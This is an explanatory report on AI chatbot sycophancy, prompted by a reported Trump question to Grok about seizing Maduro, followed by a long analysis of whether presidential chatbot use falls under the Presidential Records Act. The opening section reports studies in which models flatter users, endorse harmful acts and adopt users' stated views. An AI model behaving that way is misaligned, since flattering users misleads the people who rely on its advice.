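Sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with the user or say what the user seems to want to hear, can occur without the owner's interference. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 leading models with human respondents and found that the models affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than the humans did. In cases involving harmful acts such as deceit or lawbreaking, the models endorsed the user's behavior 47 percent of the time, according to Stanford Report (2026).

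The researchers also ran three experiments with 2,405 people. After a single conversation with a sycophantic model, participants were less willing to take responsibility for their part in a dispute. Fortune (2026) reported that they rated sycophantic and non-sycophantic answers as about equally objective. They may therefore not have noticed the flattery. These experiments concerned personal conflicts, which differ greatly from a president's military decisions, but it would be unwise to assume that politicians spot flattery more easily than other people.

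Two studies from October 2026 measured how the wording of a question affects the answer. In *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein tested 14 models on about 42,000 factual questions, with and without a user's opinion. Parikh required 106 models to answer yes or no on 20 everyday choices with no correct answer, such as what to name a cat or which job to take.

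| Wording | Average effect | Study |
|---|---|---|
| "We think the answer is" followed by a wrong answer | Accuracy fell 29 points, to 28% | Seo and colleagues |
| "An expert in this area said" followed by a wrong answer | Accuracy fell 16 points | Seo and colleagues |
| "I've settled on" one option, then a question about it | Agreement rose 24 points | Parikh |
| "Right?" after a statement, compared with a neutral question | Agreement fell 7 points | Parikh |
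| "Maybe?" in place of "right?" | Agreement was 27 points higher | Parikh |

The effect of a stated preference appeared in 105 of Parikh's 106 models, but fewer showed the fall after "right?". The models that resisted the word were mostly newer, and many of them still went along with a user who stated the preference outright. Parikh suggests they may be reacting to a familiar phrase, which would make them look less sycophantic on a test than they are in conversation.

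The studies had different results on how a user's doubt affects a model's answers. Seo and colleagues found that users who sounded unsure influenced the models least, while Parikh's models agreed more with a tentative user than a confident one. The difference may come from the questions, because a model can check a fact against what it has learned but has nothing to check a cat's name against. Trump's question falls somewhere in between, because it had an answer that nobody could look up in December 2025.

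Parikh tested five versions of Grok, from 4.20 to 4.7, all newer than the one Trump could have used. Adding "right?" had no statistically significant effect on any of them under the main wording, but adding "maybe?" made all five agree more, by 18 to 54 points. Seo and colleagues did not test Grok.

### Tests on foreign-policy decisions

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested how eight leading models, not including Grok, advise governments on nuclear policy. The researchers work at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and the AI company Scale AI. They wrote 151 scenarios, varied the country and the wording to make 9,514 prompts, and gave each prompt to every model five times.

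In the crisis scenarios, the models could recommend anything from no escalation to using nuclear weapons. They chose the same option in all five runs on only 43 percent of prompts. On 24 percent, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something milder in others. A president who asks once sees only one answer and can't tell from it that the next might be different.

Three of the eight models chose nuclear options more often, by 4 to 8 percentage points, when the researchers added that the country's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible. Which country the models were advising made a bigger difference. They chose nuclear options in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States, though some of that gap may reflect real differences in strategy.

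These were multiple-choice questions, and the researchers had no answers from human experts for comparison. They cite an earlier war game between the United States and China in which models could be more aggressive than national security experts. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) says such comparisons in realistic simulations "remain scarce". None of this research tested whether a model can predict how people will react when foreign troops seize their country's leader.

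### Two ways to ask about Maduro

Suppose a president asks, "If US forces captured Maduro, how would people in Venezuela react over the next six months?" Or he could ask, "We think Venezuelans would love it if we took Maduro out. Wouldn't they celebrate?" The second version includes his own opinion, presents it as one that others share, and asks only whether Venezuelans would celebrate.

Grok reportedly answered that many Venezuelans would probably celebrate. That would be true in reply to either question, but it leaves out most of what the first one asks, even though it sounds like a complete answer to the second. TIME's summary of Trump's question resembles the neutral version but doesn't preserve his wording. The length of the session may also have affected the answer, since Parikh notes that earlier conversation is known to increase agreement.

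A careful adviser would start with the people who would object to a foreign raid. Even the opposition's tally sheets from the 2024 election gave Maduro about 30 percent of the vote. Some of his opponents would also resent the raid, and a small number of armed loyalists could do more damage than a large crowd of unarmed ones.

The adviser would then consider what would happen after the celebrations, including who would command the army and who would govern. Finally, they would give probabilities for events that someone could check. To use invented numbers, they might put the chance of celebrations in Caracas within a week at 80 percent, and the chance that Maduro's allies would still run the government six months later at 50 percent. The second forecast would have been much more useful to Trump, because Maduro's vice president did take over.

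A chatbot can produce this kind of answer if the user asks for it. Trump could have left out his own view, asked for probabilities, and then opened a new chat to ask for the strongest case against the raid.

### Human advisers and second opinions

People flatter presidents too, and they have more to lose by disagreeing, since a president can fire them. They also have their own interests. Machado's aides wanted Maduro gone, so they were unlikely to be neutral about how Venezuelans would react. A chatbot is easier to check than a cabinet secretary in one respect, because a president can ask it the same question ten times in different words and compare the answers.

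The president can also ask a second chatbot. If Grok's answer reflected Musk's views, a rival company's model might well give a different one. A second chatbot would help less against sycophancy, because it would probably also lean toward whatever opinion he put in his question. Larger models offer some protection. Seo and colleagues found that larger models adopted users' wrong opinions less often, though they were no better at correcting their own mistakes.

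AI systems now forecast about as well as professional teams in some contests, so asking one about Venezuela was not foolish in itself. But contest questions have deadlines and clear criteria, and the organizers score the forecasts afterwards. Grok's reported answer included no probability or date, so nobody could have scored it that way.

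## Do a president's chatbot prompts count as presidential records?

Raskin and Garcia told Trump that the law required him to keep Grok's forecast. The trade publication Government Executive was more cautious, headlining Dille's article *Trump’s AI chatbot conversations may have to be preserved as presidential records* (2026). The Presidential Records Act (PRA) doesn't mention chatbots, and no court appears to have ruled on whether it covers them. But Congress defined presidential records broadly, and a typed question about a military raid fits the definition easily. A spoken question on someone else's phone or a question about the president's own reputation is harder to classify.

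### The definition

A presidential record must first be "documentary material". The U.S. Code's *Title 44—Public Printing and Documents* defines this term with a list that ranges from books and maps to motion pictures and electronic recordings. In 2014, Congress added the words "whether in analog, digital, or any other form". A chat stored on a phone or a server is clearly documentary material, but a spoken question counts only if a device records or transcribes it.

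The president, the president's immediate staff, or an EOP unit or individual "whose function is to advise or assist the President" must also have created or received the material. A president creates a prompt by typing it and receives the output when it appears on the screen. The definition doesn't require a human sender, so a machine-written answer can count as received. The lawmakers' reference to EOP advisers is slightly too simple. The Office of Management and Budget is part of the EOP but counts as an agency, so its employees' prompts generally fall under the Federal Records Act.

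Finally, the person must have created or received the material while conducting activities that "relate to or have an effect upon" the president's official or ceremonial duties. Because of the "or," a chat can meet this requirement without affecting any decision. Trump's question about Maduro would therefore qualify even if Grok's answer changed nothing, so Raskin and Garcia can be right about the record without proving that Grok influenced the raid.

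Congress's definition of presidential records excludes agency records, personal records, stocks of publications and stationery, and extra copies kept only for convenience. A chatbot composes a new answer each time, so no library holds another copy. That weakens an argument the White House might make, that asking a chatbot is like looking something up in an encyclopedia, which doesn't need to be archived. The question is also the president's own writing, and it may reveal more about his thinking than the answer does.

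### Sorting and destroying records

White House staff must, "to the extent practicable", sort material into presidential and personal records when they create or receive it, and file the two separately. Personal records are purely private or nonpublic and have no bearing on official duties. They include papers that relate exclusively to the president's own election, and diaries, unless the author uses or circulates them in government business.

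A chat can contain both presidential and personal material. Congress applied the definitions to "any reasonably segregable portion" of a document, so an aide could file a question about Venezuela as presidential and the next question, about golf, as personal.

During the term, the president alone is responsible for custody of presidential records and access to them. The Archivist of the United States, who heads the National Archives, may store copies for him but can't release them without his direction. Nobody outside the White House routinely checks the sorting while he is in office.

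A president may destroy a record only if it no longer has "administrative, historical, informational, or evidentiary value", and must first get the Archivist's views in writing. The Archivist must seek advice from congressional committees if the records may be of special interest to Congress or if consulting Congress is in the public interest. The president must then send the committees the disposal schedule and wait at least 60 days. Days when either chamber is on a break of more than three days don't count, so the wait can last for months.

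Once that period ends, the president can go ahead, as Judge John Bates of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia explains in *American Historical Association v. Trump* (2026). Neither the Archivist nor the committees have a veto, but the delay gives Congress time to pass a law protecting the records.

A chatbot account that automatically deletes old conversations bypasses this procedure. If it deletes them after 30 days, a 60-day wait could not have ended, and nobody has considered whether they had historical value.

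### A question typed on a White House account

If the president logs in to a chatbot that the White House pays for and types, "How would Venezuelans react if we captured Maduro?", both the question and the answer are presidential records, because he is asking as commander in chief about a possible military operation. The White House controls the account, but the vendor normally holds the full copy of the chat on its servers. To preserve it, staff would have to export the chat or install software that copies every exchange to a White House archive.

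It is unclear whether they do either. Bates cites a declaration from Robert Eisenhauer, the director of White House information technology, who said that the EOP was maintaining its earlier retention policy for electronic records and that a database archived text messages from work phones. In the April 2026 records policy, White House counsel David Warrington told staff to preserve material related to their duties in any medium, which would include a chat. He also barred them from permanently deleting emails or anything saved to an EOP laptop or network. But text typed into a vendor's website may never reach that network as a file, in which case the ban on deletion wouldn't preserve it.

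The copy also has to be complete. In 1993 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that a paper printout couldn't replace the electronic version of an email if it omitted details such as who had received the message and when. That part of the decision concerned the Federal Records Act, but the reasoning also fits chatbots. Different versions of Grok have given different answers to the same political question, so historians would need the model's version and the date as well as the exact words.

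Even a preserved chat would stay out of public view for years. Most presidential records become available to requesters five years after a president leaves office, but an outgoing president can restrict some categories, including national defense and foreign policy, for up to 12 years. Trump's term ends in January 2029, so the public might not see a chat about a raid until 2041.

### A question about the president's legacy

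According to TIME, Trump spent hours asking Grok about his presidency and his legacy, and some of those questions may be personal records. "Will historians like me?" resembles a private diary entry that nobody uses to run the government. "Which of my policies will historians criticize, and what should I change?" asks for advice on doing the job, so it is a presidential record. A question that only reviews what he has done in office falls in between, because it is about his official duties but he may not have been carrying them out when he asked it.

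Whether a prompt is a presidential record doesn't depend on where the president types it. A president can write a private diary at the Oval Office desk, and an order he types on a golf course is still official.

If Trump classified the legacy questions as personal, opponents would have trouble overturning his choice. President Bill Clinton recorded dozens of conversations about his time in office with the historian Taylor Branch and kept the tapes as personal property. Judicial Watch, a conservative group, sued to make the National Archives treat them as presidential records. Judge Amy Berman Jackson dismissed the case in 2012, finding that the Act leaves the classification to the president and that she couldn't order the Archives to take the tapes. She didn't rule that Clinton had classified them correctly. Still, his conversations with Branch are fairly similar to a president's conversations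 with a chatbot about his time in office.

If Trump used a White House account, the vendor would hold the whole chat, including the legacy questions, and staff would need to export all of it before separating the personal parts. If he used his own account, staff would depend on him to hand over the official parts. Removing the personal parts might also make the Venezuela exchange harder to interpret, since earlier conversation can make a model more agreeable. A historian would want to know, for example, whether Grok had been praising the president for two hours before he asked about Maduro.

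### A spoken question on Musk's phone

If Trump spoke his question into Musk's phone, there would be a record to preserve only if the app saved the audio or a transcript. Voice assistants usually convert speech to text, and many save the transcript as an ordinary chat. A saved transcript of Trump asking about Maduro would be documentary material that he created in the course of his duties, so it would be a presidential record even though he didn't own the phone.

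It also matters who asked the question. Musk had left his government post by December 2025, so if he thought of the question and typed it himself, neither the president nor an adviser in the EOP created it. Trump would probably still have received the answer if he read it on the screen. If Musk read it aloud, Trump only heard a visitor speak, so it is doubtful that he received any documentary material.

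Musk's account and his company's servers would hold the chat, and the White House would have nothing unless someone sent it a copy. The simplest solution would have been for an aide to ask Musk to export the conversation that evening, or at least to photograph the screen. Government lawyers conceded a similar gap at a hearing in May 2026. According to Bates, they acknowledged that presidential records Trump created on a personal device would typically have historical value, but that Warrington's policy didn't cover them and EOP systems wouldn't automatically preserve them. Those systems would be even less likely to preserve a chat on a visitor's phone.

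The Act also requires a president to take the necessary steps to ensure that his "activities, deliberations, decisions, and policies" are adequately documented, whether or not a transcript exists. If Trump consulted a chatbot about a military operation and the app saved nothing, an aide could have written a short memo with the date, the question and the gist of the answer. The memo wouldn't preserve the exact wording, but it would be better evidence than an unnamed official's memory ten months later.

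The government can sometimes recover official records that are held privately. In 2023 a federal judge ordered Peter Navarro, who had advised Trump in his first term, to return official emails from a private account, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the order the next year. The case gives some support to Raskin and Garcia's claim that the chats are federal property wherever they are stored. But the Justice Department brought that suit, and it is unlikely to sue Musk for a chat that Trump could ask him for.

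### Does the rule on private messaging accounts cover chatbots?

In 2014 Congress added section 2209 to cover official business on private email and messaging accounts. A president or adviser may not create or send a presidential record on such an account unless they copy an official account at the time or forward a complete copy to it within 20 days. If the rule applied to the session with Grok, the deadline passed no later than January 20, 2026.

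The rule on electronic messaging probably doesn't apply to a private chat with a bot, because Congress limited it to email and other systems that individuals use to communicate with each other, and a chatbot is not an individual. A private question to Grok is not a message to another person, though someone could argue that the rule applies because Grok is part of X, and an X account can also send messages to people. That argument is weaker for the stand-alone Grok app.

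The rule would apply if the president texted a screenshot of Grok's answer to an aide from a private account. A public post on X that asks Grok a question would be a closer case, because other people can read it and reply. The president's private chat with Grok has the least specific protection, even though it is the easiest to lose.

Section 2209 leaves a president much less room to choose what to save. In the 2026 case, the government argued that Congress could not have meant to cover informal messages with no unique information, and called the plaintiffs' reading a "senseless and indiscriminate retention mandate". Bates answered that the text of section 2209 "admits of no such exception" for messages that meet the definition of a presidential record. Without that section, the lawmakers have to rely on the general duty to take necessary steps, and a president has wide discretion over what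 those are.

The White House's rule for text messages shows what it might do with that discretion. Warrington told staff to preserve texts only when they are the sole record of a decision or government action, or contain information not available elsewhere. He also encouraged them to move any unique information into an email or memo. Bates pointed out that almost no texts would survive, because each would stop being unique once someone summarized it.

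A similar rule for chatbots would lose more information. A summary of a text message may preserve everything important in it, but a chatbot's answer can depend on whether the user ended the question with "right?" or "maybe?". An aide's memo that Grok predicted celebrations would not show whether Trump's wording had led to that answer.

### What the courts will enforce

The courts have already dealt with a similar technology. Days after Trump's first inauguration in 2017, The Wall Street Journal reported that White House staff were using apps that erase messages once the recipient has read them. Two groups, Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW) and the National Security Archive, sued to stop the practice.

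In 2018, in *Citizens for Responsibility & Ethics in Wash. v. Trump*, the district court wrote that using disappearing texts for White House business would "almost certainly run afoul" of the PRA. But it said that question was not before it, and it dismissed the groups' suit because the Act did not impose a duty specific enough for a judge to enforce in the way they had asked.

The groups appealed to the D.C. Circuit and lost again. In *Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington v. Trump*, Judge David Tatel wrote that "Richard Nixon could only have dreamed" of such apps (Tatel, 2019). But to get a writ of mandamus, an order that makes an official perform a clear legal duty, the groups had to show a "clear and indisputable" right to it. In a February 2017 memo, the White House counsel had banned the apps for official business and told staff who received official messages on them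 to send a screenshot or other copy to their work email. The court held that the memo did what the Act required.

CREW replied, citing press reports, that staff were ignoring the memo. Tatel accepted that questions remained about what was happening, but held that the court had no power to supervise the White House's everyday compliance.

He relied on two older decisions, both named *Armstrong*, from a fight over White House emails that began at the end of the Reagan administration. In 1991 the D.C. Circuit ruled that courts can't review a president's day-to-day recordkeeping. In 1993 it allowed them to review guidelines that define what counts as a presidential record, because a White House could otherwise hide agency records from the public by calling them presidential.

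Under these decisions, a written rule about chatbot records would be easier to challenge than the deletion of a chat. If the White House declared that prompts are never presidential records, a plaintiff could ask a judge to compare that rule with the Act's definition. If it told staff to save their chats and Trump deleted his own, a court would probably refuse to get involved.

Conversations that nobody writes down are even harder to litigate. In 2020, in *Citizens for Responsibility Ethics v. Trump*, Judge Jackson dismissed a complaint that Trump and his staff had failed to create and keep records of his meetings with foreign leaders, ruling that she lacked jurisdiction. The groups that sued had also argued that Trump was breaching his constitutional duty to carry out the law, but according to a summary by the legal research service Midpage, she refused to let "artful pleading" get around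 the limits on judicial review. A plaintiff who sued because nobody took notes while Trump talked to Grok would face the same obstacle.

The 2026 case went better for the plaintiffs. Bates reasoned that because the Justice Department now considers the whole Act unconstitutional, the White House could not rely on the discretion the Act gives presidents. He found that the April policy probably fell short on text messages. He also found it uncertain whether the White House would preserve records the president makes himself or follow the Act before destroying any. His preliminary order covers White House staff and offices but not Trump or Vice President Vance, CBS News reported. The order would therefore apply to an aide who used a chatbot for official work, but not to a president typing alone. If Trump sent the chat to an aide, the aide would have to keep the copy.

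### What the National Archives tells agencies

Federal agencies got more specific advice on August 21, 2026, when the National Archives told them how to treat AI material under the Federal Records Act. Lawyers had been asking about this for at least two years. EPIC's *Generative AI could raise questions for federal records laws* (2024) quotes Enid Zhou, a lawyer at the group, on a clause in the Department of Homeland Security's contract with OpenAI. She said it was unclear whether prompts were records and whether an agency could search what the company stored.

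Under the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, using a chatbot doesn't by itself create a federal record, but what officials do with the material can. The guidance tells officials to consider whether the agency relied on the material to make a decision, used it in official business, circulated it or put it into an agency system. A prompt is likely to be a record if someone saves it in an agency system and also shares it or uses it for official purposes beyond personal convenience.

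The Archives gives the example of an employee who asks a chatbot some early questions for a white paper. She leaves the chat history on in case she needs it, but then changes her topic and never uses or shares the answers. Her chat is probably not a record. But if an agency's security office captures a log of an employee's chats and uses it to investigate the employee, the log becomes a record.

An answer that stays on the servers of ChatGPT or Claude is harder to classify. In the Archives' view, the agency has not necessarily "received" it until someone downloads or otherwise captures it and uses it for official purposes. This partly answers Zhou's second question, but it leaves unclear whether a chat is a record when an official reads an answer on a vendor's website, makes a decision because of it and closes the window. The official's reliance on the answer suggests that it is, but the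 lack of a saved copy in an agency system suggests otherwise.

Critics focused on this gap. Ramzanali and Mullins (2026) warn in *Federal Employees’ AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances* that agencies that fail to create records of their AI use "effectively insulate their decisionmaking from oversight". Marcum (2026) made a similar point on the social network Mastodon, writing that prompts count as records only if agencies keep them on their own systems. He added that there seemed to have been no opportunity to comment on the policy.

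The criticism is largely fair, though agencies can't lawfully hide a decision just by not saving the chat. The guidance repeats that they must also document substantive decisions, including those made orally or electronically. But an agency could comply by recording what it decided and why, without saying that the reason came from a chatbot, and that omission would matter if the chatbot was wrong.

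The false report about the Chinese ship was clearly official, but an agency might classify the analyst's prompts as "intermediary" records, meaning material used to create a later record. The Archives lets agencies destroy intermediary records as soon as the later record exists. If the agency did so, investigators would have the false claim about nuclear components but not the exchange that produced it. Agencies can also destroy "transitory" records, which they need for less than 180 days, once they no longer need them.

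The Archives has a reasonable case for some limit. Federal employees ask chatbots to fix grammar and shorten emails, and keeping every such request would cost money and make the important ones harder to find. The Federal Records Act also limits federal records to material that an agency preserves, or should preserve, because of its value as evidence or information. But a year earlier, the U.S. Army (2025) had told the owners of its AI systems to capture and manage the records those systems generate and, according to ExecutiveGov, to ensure that "all user interactions," including prompts, were properly identified. The Archives allows agencies to set requirements this broad.

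The Colorado Freedom of Information Coalition's *Are the government’s conversations with AI accessible under public records laws* (2026) argues that the public is entitled to know about a chatbot's data and programming as well as the prompt, because all three affect its results. Federal law doesn't go that far. The Archives treats commercial products such as ChatGPT and Gemini as non-records unless an agency significantly modifies them. A vendor would also fight hard to keep its training data secret.

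### Why the guidance doesn't bind the president

The Archives wrote its guidance for agencies, and William Fischer's (2026) cover memo states that the guidance covers only requirements under the Federal Records Act. The PRA excludes agency records from its definition of a presidential record. The Archives can approve or reject an agency's schedule for destroying records, but it has no comparable power over a sitting president. Before destroying records, the president only has to ask for the Archivist's views and, in some cases, wait.

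The two laws also define a record differently.

| Issue | Agencies, under the Archives' guidance | President and close staff, under the PRA |
|---|---|---|
| What makes something a record | The agency keeps it, or should keep it, for its value as evidence or information | They create or receive it in activities that relate to official duties |
| A chat that only the vendor has stored | The agency has not necessarily "received" it | The definition has no exception for it |
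| Early research that nobody uses | Probably not a record | A record if it relates to official duties |
| Who classifies it | The agency | The president and staff |
| How to destroy a record | Follow a schedule the Archives has approved | Get the Archivist's written views first, and sometimes wait while Congress considers |

The laws differ most in how they treat material of little value. At an agency, a worthless chat may never become a record, so an employee can delete it freely. In the White House, a chat about official business becomes a record when someone creates it. If the chat has little value, the White House can seek permission to destroy it later, but can't simply delete it. Even asking a chatbot to shorten a speech would probably create a presidential record, and such a record could be useful because historians study the drafts of presidential speeches.

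The White House has promised to keep its records, though it still has reason to want a practical limit. In April, spokeswoman Abigail Jackson said that Trump would "maintain a rigorous records retention program" (Lucas, 2026, *Trump White House to Preserve Records Despite DOJ Opinion*). But if that program left out every prompt that staff hadn't saved or circulated, the White House would be using the agencies' narrower definition instead of the one Congress wrote for the president. A court may be able to review that kind of rule under the 1993 *Armstrong* decision.

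## Does the Presidential Records Act still bind this White House?

White House staff must still follow the Presidential Records Act (PRA), because a federal judge ordered them to in May 2026. The order doesn't cover Trump personally, and the Justice Department has concluded that he can ignore the whole Act because it is unconstitutional. An appeals court heard the government's case on October 16, twelve days before the date on Raskin and Garcia's letter, and appears not to have ruled by early December.

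### The Justice Department's opinion

On April 1, 2026, T. Elliot Gaiser, the head of the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), answered the White House counsel's question about whether the Presidential Records Act was constitutional. In *Constitutionality of the Presidential Records Act* (2026), he concluded that Congress never had the power to pass it and had intruded on the president's independence. The executive branch customarily treats OLC opinions as binding, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Authority to Regulate Presidential Recordkeeping*, but courts don't have to follow them.

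Gaiser starts with the nearly two centuries in which presidents owned their official papers and took them home when they left office. Congress had to ask for papers it wanted, and sometimes bought them. In 1792, when a House committee requested documents about a military campaign, George Washington's cabinet agreed that he could withhold papers if the public good required it. Gaiser admits that the country lost interesting documents this way, but points out that Congress put up with the loss.

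Watergate ended that arrangement. After resigning in 1974, Richard Nixon made a deal with the General Services Administration that would have let him order the destruction of his White House tapes. Congress responded with a law that put his tapes and papers in government custody. The Supreme Court upheld the law in 1977 in *Nixon v. Administrator of General Services*, and in 1978 Congress passed the PRA for future presidents.

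Congress can legislate only under powers the Constitution gives it, so Gaiser considers several that might support the PRA and rejects them all. He spends the most time on oversight, the power to gather information for making laws. In *Trump v. Mazars* (2020), a case about House subpoenas for Trump's financial records, the Supreme Court told judges to weigh whether Congress had a real legislative purpose, whether it could get the information elsewhere, whether it had asked for too much, and how heavily the demand burdened the president.

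Gaiser argues that the PRA fails this test, calling it "a sledgehammer" and the traditional negotiation over documents "a scalpel". He says that in 1978 Congress named no bill for which it needed the papers, and that it can usually learn how a program works from the agency that runs it. The Act also covers material about pardons and other powers that belong to the president alone. Gaiser concedes that the Act may not burden a president much personally, but says compliance takes up the time of the president's lawyers.

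Gaiser rejects the other possible sources of congressional power more briefly. He argues that Congress can't preserve papers just for the sake of history, or assume that presidents would destroy them in bad faith. Congress can regulate the records of departments it created, but he says this power doesn't extend to the presidency, which the Constitution created. Nor does he think Congress gains control of the records because it pays for the White House's computers, since the same reasoning would let it claim the papers of Supreme Court justices. Congress may also pass laws that help a president do the job, but Gaiser thinks the Presidential Records Act gets in the way.

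The 1977 decision is the biggest obstacle to his argument. Gaiser fairly points out that it concerned one former president's papers, which were in danger of destruction during criminal investigations, and that Nixon never challenged Congress's power to legislate on presidential records. He also argues that the Supreme Court was wrong because it relied on laws about agency records and underestimated the president's need for independence. Executive branch lawyers can make that argument, but only the Supreme Court can overrule its own decision.

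Gaiser also had to address OLC's own contrary advice. In 1978, an OLC lawyer told Congress that it could declare official presidential papers public property without "serious challenge". Gaiser writes that this advice "has not withstood the test of time".

He concludes that no part of the Act can survive on its own and that the president "need not further comply with its dictates".

### What the White House changed

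The next day, White House counsel David Warrington issued the policy that tells staff to keep work-related material but lets them discard most text messages. It kept many of the usual safeguards, such as barring staff from taking records when they leave and telling them to use official email and avoid personal devices "whenever possible". The government later argued in court that the policy met the Act's preservation requirements.

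The biggest change was in what obliged staff to keep records. At a hearing in May, government lawyers twice confirmed that Warrington had acted under the president's own constitutional authority, not under any statute. Staff would therefore keep records because the president wanted them to, and he could change his mind. The policy also included no procedure for destroying records. The lawyers couldn't promise that Trump would notify the Archivist before he destroyed any, so a chat might be deleted before Congress heard about it, if it heard at all.

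### The lawsuits

The American Historical Association and American Oversight, a group that uses records requests to investigate the government, sued on April 6, asking the court to declare the Act constitutional and order officials to obey it. American Oversight (2026) warned that the opinion could also block access to records of earlier presidents, including more than 700 million White House emails.

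Freedom of the Press Foundation and CREW (2026) filed a second suit on April 24. They alleged that Trump and his counsel's office had already decided the Act was unconstitutional and had asked OLC for an opinion "to that effect". If so, the opinion looks less like independent advice, though its arguments could still be right.

The historians' case first went to Judge Beryl Howell because the plaintiffs had described it as related to one of hers. The government objected, and the court randomly reassigned it to Judge John Bates, a George W. Bush appointee. Bates heard both cases together.

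The plaintiffs had to show that the new policy harmed them, so they submitted statements from historians who rely on presidential records and plan to request Trump's. The government replied that nobody could see those records for years. But a historian can't get a record in 2034 if someone deleted it in 2026, and Bates accepted that the harm would occur when the record was deleted.

### Why the judge upheld the Act

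The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled for the plaintiffs on May 20. Judge Bates found the Act "likely constitutional", the standard for a preliminary order, and based that finding on two powers of Congress.

One comes from the Property Clause, which lets Congress make rules for "the Territory or other Property belonging to the United States". The government's lawyers argued that nobody at the founding expected this to cover a president's papers, and that Congress can't turn private property into public property just by passing a law. Bates replied that the words cover any kind of property, and that the Supreme Court had applied them to electricity from a federal dam and wild animals on federal land.

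The harder question is whether the papers belonged to the United States in the first place. In 1992, the D.C. Circuit held that Nixon had owned his papers and that the government owed him compensation for taking them. Bates distinguished that case because Congress passed the PRA before any president it covers took office. The government generally owns what its officials produce at work, he reasoned, so Congress could claim future presidents' records before those presidents had any right to them. A president is then like an employee who joins a company after it has announced that it owns its staff's work. Gaiser would object that a president doesn't work for Congress, and much of the case depends on whether that difference matters.

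The government conceded that White House paper and computers belong to the United States. But Trump reportedly used Grok on Musk's phone, which the government doesn't own, so a rule based on who owned the equipment wouldn't cover that chat. Bates's rule is based on the official's work, so it could still cover a president's official question on any device.

The other power comes from the Necessary and Proper Clause, which lets Congress pass laws that help any part of the government carry out its functions. The Supreme Court relied on it in 1882 to uphold a ban on certain federal employees soliciting political money from one another. Bates reasoned that the PRA similarly promotes honest and efficient government, partly by giving each president access to a predecessor's records. He wrote that Gaiser's opinion mentioned neither power. That criticism is fair for the Property Clause, but Gaiser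 does discuss whether the Act helps the president do his job.

Bates then considered whether the Act interferes too much with the presidency. The government argued that advisers will hold back unpopular advice if they expect the public to read it, and that they can't be sure a future president will assert executive privilege or a court will accept the claim. Bates answered that records stay closed for years after a president leaves office, and that a former president can still go to court to protect them. The government also offered no evidence of how burdensome compliance is. Bates added that every president since the Act took effect had complied with it, including Trump in his first term, and that Warrington's policy imposed similar work on staff.

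The argument that the prospect of publication discourages candid advice is less persuasive for chatbots. Grok has no job or reputation to protect, so that prospect won't make its answers less candid. But it might make a president more careful about what he asks, and some presidents may want to test a bad idea without historians reading about it.

Bates called the 1977 ruling highly informative but did not treat it as settling the case, noting that the earlier law responded to one president's misconduct. He found *Mazars* even less relevant because the House had relied in that case on an unwritten power to investigate, while the PRA rests on powers written in the Constitution. The plaintiffs claim that the Supreme Court has already rejected the government's position. Bates's decision is more cautious, which leaves an appeals court more room to disagree.

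### Whom the order covers

In the second suit, *Freedom of the Press Foundation v. Trump*, Bates (2026) ordered White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, the EOP, the White House Office and the vice president's office to comply fully with the Act, preserve presidential records and adopt retention policies that met its requirements, all starting at 9 a.m. on May 26. They also had to send the order to the employees it covers and tell the court by May 28 what they had done. His order in the historians' case extends to the National Security Council's staff.

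Bates's order does not cover Trump, because courts generally can't direct a president's official work. The D.C. Circuit has never tried to, even for duties that leave a president no choice. But Bates wrote that the president must carry out the duties in the Act, so Trump still has a legal obligation, though this order can't enforce it.

The historians and American Oversight had asked Bates to make officials tell the court about any known case in which Trump destroyed records, kept them for personal use or otherwise failed to maintain them. An aide who saw him delete an official chat would then have had to report it. Bates refused, calling the idea unadministrable and overly intrusive, so his order gives nobody outside the White House a reliable way to learn of such cases.

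### The appeal

The administration appealed, arguing only that the entire Act is unconstitutional on its face, according to American Oversight's *Watchdogs, Historians Urge Appeals Court to Uphold Order Blocking Trump's Evasion* (2026). The challengers replied on August 19 that the government therefore had to show either that the Act is invalid in every situation or that its invalid parts can't be separated from the rest. They said the government had shown neither and had conceded that the Act serves legitimate purposes in some contexts.

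That standard is demanding, which makes Gaiser's point about separating the provisions more important. A court could accept his concerns about publication and still uphold the duty to preserve. A president's chats would then still exist, though historians might wait much longer to read them.

American Oversight's *Lawmakers, National Security Veterans, and Former U.S. Archivists Urge Appeals Court* (2026) summarizes the briefs that three groups filed on August 26 in support of the challengers. In the first, 106 members of Congress described the hearings and compromises behind the Act. They pointed out that Congress had considered the risk to candid advice and made allowances for executive privilege. This partly answers Gaiser's claim that Congress had no valid purpose, though he would say that careful drafting doesn't give Congress a power it lacks.

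Raskin and Garcia probably both signed that brief. The House Democrats' announcement included statements from both, and the signers included senior members of the committees that oversee federal records. But American Oversight doesn't list the signers' names, and the statements don't prove that Raskin and Garcia signed.

The second brief came from 25 former national security officials who had served presidents of both parties, including the former CIA directors John Brennan and Michael Hayden. They argued that the Act helps a sitting president, because a predecessor's notes of conversations with foreign leaders often exist nowhere else. Without the Act, a departing president could keep the notes, and a foreign government could misrepresent what that president had promised. A chat about seizing a foreign leader could similarly help a successor, since it might show what the president expected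 to happen afterwards.

In the third brief, seven former leaders of the National Archives said that the Archives does most of the practical work and that compliance is now largely routine for IT systems. That may well be true of email, which office systems can archive automatically. This is less clear for chats on a vendor's servers, though exporting them is hardly a constitutional burden.

In press accounts of the October 16 argument, the judges seemed to favor the challengers. Law360's *DC Circ. Questions Trump Records Ownership Claim* says they pressed the government's lawyer to identify a limit to the president's authority over his work documents. Raw Story's *Judge rips Trump DOJ lawyer to his face over ‘sad’ push* (2026), which relays a New York Times report, says the panel appeared "deeply doubtful" of the government's position and one judge called it "sad". Sharp questioning doesn't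 always predict the ruling, since judges sometimes press hardest on the side they end up supporting.

*Appeals court questions Trump push to own presidential records* (Hallas, 2026) connects the dispute to the investigation of Trump for keeping classified files at Mar-a-Lago, his Florida home. Gaiser cites the resulting prosecution as a sign of how much attitudes to presidential papers have changed. Trump therefore has a personal reason to want the Act gone, though that doesn't make the constitutional argument wrong.

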